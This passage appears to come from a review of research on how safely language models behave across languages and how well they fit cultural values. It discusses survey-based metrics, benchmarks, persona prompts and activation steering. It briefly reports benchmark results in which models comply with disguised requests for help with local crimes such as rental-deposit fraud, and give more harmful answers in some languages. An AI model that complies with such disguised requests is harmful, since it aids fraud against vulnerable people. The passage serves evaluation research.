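$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

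Four of these parameters do most of the work.

| Parameter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | How safe the model is in general |
| $\beta_i$ | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | How much harder the language is across all prompts and models |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | How much harder this one prompt is in this one language |

$\alpha_i$ measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and $\delta_{jL}$ measures how strong or weak a particular model is in a language. For English, $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\delta$ are all zero.

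With $\alpha=1$ and $\delta=0$, a model with $\theta=2$ answers an English prompt with $\beta=0$ safely 88% of the time, since $\sigma(2)=0.88$. If Swahili is harder by $\gamma=0.5$, the rate drops to 82%. If a poor translation makes this one prompt harder by a further $\tau=1$, it drops to 62%. The analysis can tell a faulty prompt from a difficult language because that $\tau$ doesn't affect other Swahili prompts.

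The data alone can't determine these values, though. Adding 1 to $\gamma$ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from every Swahili $\tau$ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages, held their $\tau$ close to zero, and assumed that most other values of $\tau$ are small as well. A similar ambiguity affects $\gamma$ and $\delta$. If every model is less safe in Swahili, we can't tell from the equation whether Swahili is hard to process or every developer neglected it. Zhang and colleagues call $\gamma$ "language processing difficulty", but it would include both effects.

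For this reason, the equation alone can't identify poor comprehension or bad translation. Zhang and colleagues checked responses from xAI's Grok models for comprehension failures, which could pass for refusals. These made up 2.2% of the total, and correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point.

Native speakers rated the translation of 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable problems or worse in 106 (11%). Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but a few serious errors had large effects. One changed a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up, so the score may count a harmless answer as a failure.

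The native speakers also examined 30 prompts that had perfect translations and extreme values of $\tau$. They saw a cultural mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to an American institution or wording that sounded less threatening in their language. The sample is small and leaves out Swahili and Javanese, which had the largest shares of prompts that were harder than expected for the language as a whole (34% and 44%).

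### When English is the weaker language

The older studies that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed found much higher failure rates in low-resource languages. One found that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. But 22 of the 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested did worst in English. Across all the Grok configurations, the failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

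The "three times" figure is also less informative than it sounds, because a ratio depends heavily on the English rate. On XSafety, ChatGPT was unsafe 37 times as often in Bengali as in English, and Vicuna, an early open model, 14 times as often. Yet 81.6% of Vicuna's Bengali answers were unsafe, against 37.4% of ChatGPT's. Both models date from 2023, and ratios from that period are weak evidence about models whose developers have since worked on other languages.

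The 22 configurations that did worst in English include some models more than once, because the 61 configurations are 16 models, each run at up to four settings for randomness. When Zhang and colleagues used one setting per model, six of the 16 did worst in English. The 22 comprised all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Most of the 16 models are the small, fast versions that companies sell alongside their flagship models.

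The prompts were written in English, so they may be more effective in English than in translation. Zhang and colleagues address this objection by repeating the test on XSafety, where 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English. This answers the objection better than they suggest, because most of XSafety's prompts were first written in Chinese, so its English versions are mostly translations too. However, the group that did worst in English changed, with eight Grok configurations dropping out and eight GPT ones joining. The reversal looks real, but which models show it seems to depend on the test.

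Nobody has yet explained why some models complied with harmful requests more often in English than in low-resource languages such as Bengali. When Zhang and colleagues read a sample of the responses, they found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages. Perhaps these models had more training in being helpful in English and so complied more readily. If so, their low failure rate in Bengali is partly a side effect of limited training, and they might also be less helpful with harmless Bengali requests.

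Failures in low-resource languages were also less predictable, since the ten responses to one prompt differed more often than in English. Suppose two languages both have a failure rate of 10%. In one, a tenth of the prompts fail every time, so a developer can find them by testing each prompt once and then add training examples that address them. In the other, every prompt fails one time in ten, so testing each prompt once will show no failure for about 90% of them, although none is reliably safe.

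## How is a model's fit to a culture's values measured?

Most researchers measure a model's fit to a culture's values by comparing its answers with what people told an interviewer. Judges can usually agree on whether a model refused to help with a fraud, but a question such as whether a grown son should defer to his father has no single correct answer for Indonesia, because Indonesians themselves disagree about it. The usual source of interview data is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has questioned representative samples in many countries since the 1980s.

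### From a survey question to a score

One WVS question is whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, a bad thing, or something the respondent wouldn't mind. Suppose 60% of people in one country choose "good", 30% "don't mind" and 10% "bad", once the researcher has weighted the respondents to match the population. The researcher then gives a model the same question and options. To get the model's percentages, the researcher can either sample many answers and count them or read off the probability the model gives each option as its next token.

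The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) turns the two sets of percentages into one number. Let $p_i$ be the share of people who choose option $i$, $q_i$ the model's share, and $m_i$ the average of the two. Then

$$\text{JSD}=\frac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Each sum is the KL divergence of one distribution from the average of the two. Preference tuning uses the same measure as a penalty. The result, in bits, is 0 when the percentages are identical and 1 when the people and the model have no answers in common.

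If the model answers 10/30/60, the average is 35/30/35, and the people's sum is

$$0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.35}+0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.3}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.35}\approx 0.47+0-0.18=0.29$$

The model's sum is the same by symmetry, so the JSD is about 0.29. For a model that always answers "good", the average is 80/15/5, the two sums are 0.15 and 0.32, and the JSD is about 0.24. That model always gives the country's most popular answer, but it scores almost as badly as the model with the opinions reversed.

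JSD also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answered "good", a model that always answered "don't mind" and one that always answered "bad" would both have a JSD of 1 bit. Some researchers therefore use the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, $W$, which is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move for the two distributions to match. With $N$ options, they report a "representativeness" of $1-W/(N-1)$, where 1 is a perfect match.

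| Model's answers (good / don't mind / bad) | JSD in bits | Representativeness | Chance of agreeing with a random citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0 | 1 | 46% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 60% |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 21% |

By JSD, a model that picks answers at random is closer to this country's distribution of answers than one that always gives the majority's answer. The last column shows why that matters. A model used to simulate an opinion poll needs to reproduce the spread of opinion, but someone who wants advice is better off with the majority's view than with a randomly chosen person's, unless the model can tell which part of the population the user belongs to.

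### Putting a country on a map

The Inglehart–Welzel map uses WVS data to place each country on two axes, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) describes how researchers compute the positions from ten indicators: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, an index of materialism and an index of autonomy. Principal component analysis finds weighted sums of these indicators that capture as much of the variation between respondents as possible. The first two sums become the axes, and a country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

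The two axes capture 39% of the variation in the answers, so the map leaves out most of the differences between respondents. For instance, trusting others and signing petitions both count towards self-expression, so a country with high trust and few petition signers can appear close to one with low trust and many signers. The map hardly covers family, except through the autonomy index, which draws on the qualities people want children to learn.

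When Greco and colleagues gave a model these questions without assigning it a persona, its answers placed it in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map. The 21 models in the Community Alignment study clustered in the same quarter. Distances on the map can mislead, though, because a country's position averages people who disagree. If "good" scores 1, "don't mind" 0.5 and "bad" 0, the country in the example averages 0.75, while the model that always says "good" scores 1. A model can therefore look more extreme than any country only because it never varies its answer.

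*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were close together, near the middle of almost every dimension. A country whose people are also near the middle will then look well represented, even if the model would have given much the same answers for any other country.

### Does a model that speaks better Danish fit Danes better?

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, used the WVS to test whether cultural fit improves with language ability. They compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 with three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. A typical prompt told the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and report their responses. It named no country, so the language was the only clue to who these people were. The study didn't ask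 for the models' own opinions.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imagined response as for or against, which gave the share in favour of each topic. The researchers calculated the same shares from the survey and measured fit as the rank correlation between the two sets of shares. A model fits Denmark well if the topics its imagined Danes support most are also the ones real Danes support most.

In all four languages, Gemma models with better language scores also had better cultural fit. Among the OpenAI models, the relationship was positive and statistically significant only in English, and it was negative in Dutch. The OpenAI result is not clear-cut, however, because the estimated effect in Portuguese (0.089) was nearly as large as in English (0.11). Overall, better language ability does not reliably bring better cultural fit. Each family has only three models, and all four languages have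 plenty of text online.

The models' consistency predicted fit much better than their language ability did. Rystrøm and colleagues measured consistency by correlating a model's answers with its own answers to the same topics on other occasions. Resampled survey data gave 0.66 to 0.84 for people, and the models scored lower. Part of the link with fit is arithmetic, because noise weakens any correlation, roughly as

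$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{c_{\text{model}}\;c_{\text{people}}}$$

where the two $c$ terms are the consistencies. If a model's consistency were 0.4 and the people's 0.8, even perfect underlying agreement would show up as a correlation of only 0.57. The highest fit in the study was about 0.4, so noise could account for some of the shortfall. Still, most pairs of countries in the survey correlate at 0.7 to 0.95 with each other, which means that one country's public is usually a better guide to another's opinions than any of these models was.

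They also checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of the language's own speakers. This was true of five of the six models in Dutch, three in Danish, and none in Portuguese. But imagined respondents show what a model expects people to think. A model could predict Indonesian opinion perfectly and still give advice that doesn't reflect it, such as telling Barkin's friend to set boundaries.

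### Public opinion in Asia

Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, directly asked models questions from three Pew Research Center surveys covering 12 Asian countries and territories. They hired translators to put the questions into local languages, then compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer option with the public's weighted answers. Their main conclusion is that models represent public opinion well on general social questions but badly on religion.

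There is little evidence that religion is a special weakness for GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Representativeness was modestly lower on religious questions, at about 90% for both models, than on non-religious ones, at 95.2% for GPT-4o mini and 94.6% for Gemini. But GPT-4o mini scored lower on demographic questions (88.8%) than on religion, and Gemini scored slightly lower on miscellaneous non-religious questions (89.5%) than on religion. Measured by JSD, neither model was further from the public on religion than on other topics.

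The results for small open models look much worse, but they are hard to interpret. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 has a representativeness of 0.95 for Taiwan and a JSD of 0.88. Those figures can't both describe the same ordinary questions. Any answer that differs must move at least one step along the scale, so the average JSD can't exceed $W$, and with four options and a representativeness of 0.95, $W$ is only 0.15. The high score probably comes from non-religious questions and the high divergence from religious ones. If so, the model's answers on religion had almost nothing in common with Taiwanese opinion.

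Asking questions in local languages improved the fit on this measure. Gemma 3's divergence from Sri Lankan opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.32 when it was asked in Sinhala instead of English. A related measure, the Hellinger distance, fell only from 0.49 to 0.47, so the size of the improvement depends on which measure is used.

Shankar and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rate the plausibility of descriptions of Indian religious groups. It rated negative descriptions of Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis as more plausible than positive ones, and did the opposite for Hindus and Sikhs. An opinion survey would not reveal this, since a model can reproduce a country's average view of religion and still favor negative descriptions of some religious groups.

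### Tests with an answer key

Other tests replace opinion questions with ones whose answers local people can mark right or wrong. For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 500 everyday questions, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack, and had five people from each of 16 countries or regions answer them. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any of theirs. Models of the time averaged 79% accuracy for the United States in English and 12% for Ethiopia in Amharic.

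Those scores are out of date, at least for the multiple-choice version. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition built on BLEnD, lists GPT-4.1 at 95% for the United States and 77% for Ethiopia, and its best entry at 98.5% overall. But this version is easier because, as *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) explains, the questions are in English and the four options represent different countries, so a model that recognises the American, Korean and Greek answers can find the Ethiopian one by elimination.

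*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can judge behaviour by a local norm. GPT-4 wrote the test's 2,633 short stories from an Australian guide to etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Michael clears his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this was acceptable, and the answer for Egypt is no, because guests there should leave a little food. Some prompts give the rule itself, others give the country and a general value, and others give only the country.

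These versions help separate reasoning from knowledge. If a model fails even when given the rule, it can't apply the rule. If it succeeds with the rule but fails when given only the country's name, it either never learned the norm or doesn't recall it. GPT-4 got 87.6% right with the rule, while the best models got 51 to 56% with the country alone. People scored 95.6% with the rule and 91.6% with the country and value, although the second figure comes from just 36 stories.

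Some of the models' errors are debatable. In a Mexican story, Alex shares his lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly. The correct label is "neutral" because the rule is about complimenting the food, but most people would call sharing lunch acceptable. The better models got only 42% of the neutral stories right, even when given the rule.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what models do unprompted. It has 100 scenarios for each of ten countries, in which a cultural problem is a minor detail of a larger request. A user in Türkiye, for example, might ask for help with a plan that includes throwing away bread, which many Turks consider disrespectful. Two native speakers per country chose the final scenarios, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each response pointed out the problem.

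Ten leading models recognised 83.2% of the problems when a short question raised them directly, but only 49.9% when the problem was buried in a task, and all ten did worse on the buried version. This quantifies Barkin's finding about *malu*. The models missed 62% of the problems for India, but they also missed 30% of the American ones, presumably not for lack of American text, so some of the drop must be ordinary inattention to detail. The scoring may also be too strict, since a model that left the bread out of its plan without comment would get no credit.

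A separate part of the benchmark uses disguised requests for help with local crimes, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposit that Korean tenants pay. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at detecting cultural problems (76%) but complied with 43% of these requests. Grok 4.20 complied with fewer (31%) but detected only 25% of the cultural problems. A model's refusal record is therefore a poor guide to its cultural awareness. Local development doesn't guarantee that awareness either, since most of the 27 locally developed models detected fewer than 15% of the problems in their own country.

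| Instrument | What the model has to do | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| WVS or Pew question | Pick an option | A stated disposition |
| Imagined respondents | Predict what people would say | Knowledge of opinion |
| BLEnD | Name an everyday fact | Knowledge |
| NormAd, rule given | Apply the rule to a story | Reasoning |
| NormAd, country only | Recall the norm and apply it | Knowledge and reasoning |
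| XL-SafetyBench, cultural part | Notice a problem during another task | A disposition to use what it knows |
| XL-SafetyBench, attacks | Resist a disguised local crime | A disposition to refuse |

### Do the answers depend on the question's format?

The most damaging criticism of the survey method is that a model may have no stable opinion to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They then reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

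Small changes in wording have similar effects. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) reports that LaMDA, a 2022 Google model, gave conflicting answers about family depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant".

Part of the instability arises because Khan and colleagues set the models to give only their most probable answer. If a model gives "agree" 51% and "disagree" 49%, a two-point shift reverses the recorded answer even though the percentages have hardly changed. Using the full percentages avoids this, and averaging over both orders cancels much of a model's preference for whichever option comes first. Johnson's benchmark averages over paraphrases and corrects for a model's bias towards particular answer words. These corrections are sensible, but an average over contradictory answers still poorly predicts what a model will tell a user who words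 the question in one particular way.

Khan and colleagues also had models rate pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone. Some of the changes they made to this task weren't trivial. A model asked for reasons before its rating, for example, might reasonably reach a different verdict, as a person might. Asking for reasons first shifted the preference between long-term and short-term outlooks by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it made almost no difference on attitudes to hierarchy (0.015), so instability varies a good deal from one value to another.

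Khan and colleagues' best example shows the effect of leaving out a neutral option. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. When given a five-point scale that included "no preference", GPT-4o chose that option for every pair of countries. On a four-point scale without it, its answers again produced a ranking of countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking was largely a product of the format. Their warning is fair, but "no preference" may only be a way of declining the question, like many of the neutral answers in WildChat.

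### Advice and averages

Picking an option is very different from giving advice, as both Arif's scenarios and the buried problems in XL-SafetyBench suggest. Surveys are still useful mainly because they provide decades of answers from representative samples, and no such record exists for advice. Neither Rystrøm's group nor Shankar's tested whether a good survey score predicts advice that local people would approve of. Until someone does, a survey score is best treated as an easy first check.

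National figures also hide disagreement. In BLEnD, an average of only 3.2 of the five local annotators supported the most popular answer to a question, and those questions were about everyday topics such as snacks and sports, not family relationships. Comparing full distributions shows how much people disagree but not who disagrees. Suppose half of a country's people live in cities, half live in villages, and the two groups hold opposite views. A model that chooses between the views with equal probability for each user has a JSD of zero but gives both groups the wrong answer half the time.

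Calculating separate scores by region, religion or age works for large groups but is harder for small ones. A national sample of 1,500 Indonesians may include only a few dozen Minangkabau, too few to estimate their opinions precisely, and a survey conducted only in the national language could miss some of them altogether.

### What a sound measurement would include

A researcher testing whether a model fits the people around Barkin's friend would have to start with questions about family. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on one or two cultural dimensions and found that the groups barely resembled those based on all six, whether the scores came from people or from models. A model that matches Indonesians on religion may therefore be far from them on what brothers owe each other.

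Each question would need several wordings in the local language, both orders of the options, and versions with and without a neutral choice. The score would also need reference points. In the example country, ten answers drawn at random from its own citizens would diverge from the national figures by about 0.04 on average, and a model that guesses diverges by 0.08, so a reported JSD of 0.07 on such a question is only slightly better than guessing. The divergence between Indonesians and, say, Malaysians would show whether the model's answers were any closer to Indonesians' than those of a neighbouring country.

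The researcher would then have the same model give open-ended advice on the same topics, without telling it that culture was at issue, and ask panels from named communities to rate the advice. Comparing these ratings with the survey scores would show whether the scores, which are cheaper to collect, predict the ratings. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design before collecting any answers, as social scientists often do. Otherwise, a developer could keep trying different combinations of wordings, scales and distance formulas until the model appeared to fit Indonesian values.

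## Can prompts, steering or a written constitution make up for missing data?

A developer whose model fits Indonesian values badly can try several remedies before collecting new data. The simplest is to put more information in the prompt. If Barkin's friend adds that he lives in Yogyakarta, the model can only draw on what it has already learned about families there. But if he explains that in his family a complaint goes through an uncle, the model may not need to know anything about Java, because he has supplied the rule himself. For a value that the training data lack, the success of prompting therefore depends on whether the model can act on a description of that value.

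### Three ways to name a country

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions, for 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic with Egypt. In separate versions of the prompt, the user said "I am from Egypt", told the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, or asked how someone from Egypt would answer. Another version asked the question in the local language without naming a country.

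They measured the distance $d$ between the model's answer and the public's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared it with the distance for the same question in plain English:

$$\text{improvement}=d(\text{plain English answer},\text{public})-d(\text{new answer},\text{public})$$

A positive number means that the prompt moved the model closer to the public.

| Model | Local language only | User states country | Model answers as a citizen | Model predicts a citizen's answer |
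|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, although Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions. The models improved most on religion and did poorly on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. Improvements were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues think the models represent each culture only coarsely, which helps with large differences but not with fine ones.

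The improvements look tiny partly because of how distance is measured. Each model gave one answer per question, and for the country in the earlier example, which split 60/30/10 over respect for authority, even the best single answer has a distance of 0.25. GPT-5.4's average distance when predicting was 0.27, which may not be far above the lowest possible.

The weak results for users who stated their country are also less damning than they look, because every prompt told the model to choose the option closest to "your view" if unsure. A user being Egyptian is no obvious reason for the model's own view to change. The same instruction could have worsened the predictions too.

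GPT-5.4 can predict Egyptian opinion far better than it expresses it when an Egyptian asks. This looks like the gap Veselovsky and colleagues described between what models have learned about a place and their default answers. If a model can predict an opinion from a country's name, it has learned something about that opinion, though perhaps only an outsider's version. But when naming the country doesn't change the answer, the value may be missing or the prompt may be a poor way to elicit it.

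### Does a country's name change the advice?

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice instead of opinions. The ten dilemmas, posed for users in ten countries, covered subjects such as arranged marriage and an eldest child who wants to move abroad. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Naming the country in an English prompt made the advice more collectivist in all three models, by 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations, but the comparison rests on only ten English responses per model to prompts that named no country.

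Language was a less dependable cue. When the country was already named, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist (by 0.14 points) and Gemini's slightly more individualist (also by 0.14 points). GPT-5.4's advice did not clearly change.

Jeripity Venkata's main finding is that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local values. I would not put much weight on that number, because it subtracts a country's average answer to one survey question from a judge's rating of a page of advice, and the same score may not mean the same thing on both scales. The topics don't always match either, since the advice on arranged marriage is compared with the public's attitude to divorce.

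The differences between countries have a similar problem. Nigeria had the largest gap (+1.85) and Japan the only negative one (−0.43). He attributes Japan's gap to outdated stereotypes of the Japanese as group-minded. But Nigeria also had the lowest survey score (1.94) and Japan the highest (4.07), so a model whose advice scored 3.6 everywhere would have gaps of about +1.7 and −0.5 without any stereotype. A third of the Nigerian prompts were also apparently in English with no country named, so the models had no cue to adapt. Uniform advice explains India's result less well. It would give India a gap of about +1.5, but the reported gap is +0.82, so the models probably did adapt their advice for Indian users.

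### Chinese models with American answers

A developer from the right country might do more than prompts, which do little. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones. They used 19 survey items on whether acts such as divorce can be justified, and a 36-item moral questionnaire. They gave both in English and Chinese, and either told the model that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or didn't mention nationality. They compared the answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people, using a similarity score. The score is 1 when two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

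All the models were closer to the Americans. On the survey items, the Americans' lead in similarity was about 0.30. Matching the language to the respondents raised similarity by 0.042, matching the persona by 0.038 and matching the developer's country by 0.008. Together, these gains come to less than a third of the lead.

The moral questionnaire is a weaker test because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Even a model that gave exactly the average Chinese answers would therefore appear to lean slightly American. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that every model leaned further towards the Americans than the Chinese average did.

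Much of the difference on the survey came from a few questions. Answers from the models and the American respondents were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than those from the Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming benefits without being entitled to them. These results don't show how the models would respond to a question about a quarrel between brothers.

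Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the cause, because the companies don't publish their training data. They suggest English web text, training on the output of American models, and tuning that stresses harmlessness, a value that resembles the moral dimension on which Americans and models scored highest. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on GPT output. If this practice is common, Chinese models could have inherited opinions from American ones even through maths answers, as the smaller models did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

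A persona that changes little is weak evidence that these models lack knowledge of Chinese values, because a differently worded question can bring some of that knowledge out. Qwen3-235B was in both this study and the one by Wedgwood and colleagues, where China was among the countries for which prediction helped most.

### Steering from inside the network

A developer with access to a model's activations can use activation steering instead of relying on written instructions. This method, which Li and colleagues used against toxicity, adds a fixed vector to the activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried steering models along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

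They wrote 600 dilemmas with two options each. In one, a company wants to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the policy. For half of the dilemmas, they ran the model on the situation with each option and recorded the activations at a given layer. If $a_i^+$ is the activation with, say, the secular option and $a_i^-$ the one with the traditional option, the steering vector is the average difference over $n$ dilemmas:

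$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(a_i^+-a_i^-\right)$$

When the model faces a new dilemma, they replace the activation $h$ with

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards secular choices, and a negative one towards traditional choices. The other half of the dilemmas served as the test set, and the models' probabilities for the two options determined their positions on the map.

The vector contains no information about any country. Dang and colleagues chose the value of $\alpha$ that brought the model closest to the target country's position in the survey. Vietnam's position on the map therefore comes from the survey, while the meaning of "more traditional" comes from the model. Steering can strengthen a contrast that the model already represents, but it can't add knowledge the model lacks, such as which uncle to ask.

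Steering is also imprecise. It moved the three small models they tested (with 3 or 4 billion parameters) by quite different amounts, and a push along one axis also moved the models along the other. For example, if two directions of length one have an overlap, $v_1\cdot v_2$, of 0.5, a push of size $\alpha$ along the first also moves the model by $0.5\alpha$ along the second. A developer who wanted more weight on religion might also get less tolerance of outsiders. Dang and colleagues found the same coupling with prompts, and point out that it resembles correlations in the human survey data. The coupling is therefore reasonable for guessing a stranger's values, but it poorly represents a community that combines the two axes unusually.

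They also compared prompting with a bare country name to prompting with a profile built from the country's average survey answers, on the same values that the dilemmas tested. The profile fitted better, especially for Vietnam and India. They take this as a sign that the model already had the cultural information but that it was hard to reach. But the profile itself supplied much of that information, so the result is better evidence that a model can use a description of a culture's values than that prompting can draw out what it has already learned.

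### Describing a value in words

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tested more directly how well a model can work from descriptions of people's values. They took real people's answers to the survey items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and turned each answer into a short statement of what that person values. A model then answered other survey questions as that person would, and they averaged its answers across many people to predict the country's average.

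In most combinations of 12 models and ten countries, these descriptions gave smaller errors than a country's name or a list of demographic facts. The gains were largest for countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality to the description helped only modestly, so the statements about values had already conveyed most of what the country's name could. (The answers were still less varied than real people's, which the researchers corrected with a separate adjustment.)

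This doesn't yet show that a model can use a value absent from its training data. If the description says that God is very important to someone, the model still needs pretraining to infer what that person probably thinks about divorce. Social scientists have also spent decades writing about every value on the map.

The stronger argument is that a model can follow an unfamiliar value by combining familiar concepts. Suppose a village has a rule that a younger brother may not complain about an older one to his face, but may tell their mother's brother, who raises the matter without saying who complained. The rule is unwritten, so no corpus contains it. Yet a model that has learned about brothers, uncles, complaints and secrets can read the rule in a prompt and give advice that follows it. If every value is a combination of familiar concepts, as this one is, the strict claim is false, because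 the pretraining data needs to contain only the concepts, not the value itself. A developer could even tune the model on advice the model wrote with the rule in its prompt, so that users no longer had to supply the rule.

Earlier results support this. GPT-4 judged most of NormAd's stories correctly when the prompt gave the rule. The models that Arif and colleagues tested often followed a norm even when it was false. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could use information in the prompt that they had not learned in training.

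### Why a definition may not be enough

The argument holds only if a sentence can state the value. Philosophers have long doubted this for words such as "cruel", "brave" and "rude", which both describe conduct and judge it. Bernard Williams called these thick ethical concepts and contrasted them with thin ones such as "good" and "wrong". John McDowell argued that someone who doesn't understand the point of a thick concept can't work out from a neutral description which new cases it covers. A child learns what is rude from hundreds of corrections, and most adults would struggle to write a rule that picked out the same behavior.

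*Malu* looks like a thick concept. A prompt can define it as an awareness of one's place among other people, but that definition isn't enough to determine whether a junior employee should feel *malu* when her boss praises her in front of older colleagues. An Indonesian reader would probably have an answer at once. A model with only the definition has to fill the gap, most likely with English "embarrassment".

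This is a good reply to the idea that one sentence is always enough, but it doesn't support the strict claim, because if people learn a concept from cases, a developer can supply cases in the prompt or in tuning. It does support the claim that missing data makes alignment take more work. A model that has read thousands of Indonesian stories about *malu* would need few further cases, while one that has read none might need many. Even that model might not start from nothing, since it may have read a good deal about related concepts, such as *hiya* in the Philippines.

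Researchers could measure how much a definition leaves out. They could give a model the definition of malu alone, then with ten judged cases, then with a hundred, and compare its verdicts on new cases with those of Indonesians. If the model did nearly as well with the definition alone as with the hundred cases added, the thick-concept reply would fail for malu.

Describing values in a prompt can also fail because the model distorts them. In 2021, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-3 with very little tuning to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works with strong commitments to particular values (*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, 2026). The prompts therefore contained the values, but GPT-3 summarised Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty, Simone de Beauvoir's feminism as dating advice that assumed women have a fixed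 nature, and Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal as a case for controlling immigration.

GPT-3's training data surely covered feminism and gun control, so the data wasn't missing in these cases. Even with the value in its prompt as well, the model wrote something closer to its defaults. Models that follow instructions well are much less likely to do this, and a base model from 2021 was unreliable at summarising anything. GPT-3 preserved the values in United Nations documents better, which Johnson and colleagues attribute to wording that many countries had negotiated. Another possible reason is that such documents are worded alike and were common in GPT-3's training data.

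### Writing the values into training

Constitutional AI moves the description from the prompt into tuning. The developer writes a document of principles, called a constitution. A model revises its own responses to fit the principles and is trained on the revisions. An AI judge then uses the same principles to compare responses for reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses this method for Claude, and one of its published principles was to choose the "least discriminatory" response. The judge has to decide what counts as discriminatory, and that decision depends on what it learned from other data.

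*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested whether Claude adapts its values to a user's country. Pourdavood chose 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries disagree most and rewrote each one as a request for advice. In one, a father says that his 19-year-old son has come out as gay and the grandparents want the father to call it wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 answered each request once with no country mentioned and once for each of 12 countries, with "I'm writing to you from [country]" added before the request. Another copy of Claude then placed the advice on the original survey scale.

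The country made almost no difference to the advice. Pourdavood could compare the advice with a country's survey average in 545 cases, and in three quarters of them the position didn't change. Of the 138 positions that did change, 60% moved towards the country's average and 40% away from it. The average shift was about 0.11 standard deviations, and no country's shift was statistically significant.

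In his summary, Claude changed its framing but not its values. But even the framing changed little from country to country and depended much more on the topic. Claude gave a plain recommendation in 80% of its answers on gender and family, compared with 13% on moral questions such as abortion, where it usually set out several views and leaned towards one. It deferred to the user's culture or values in only 3.5% of answers.

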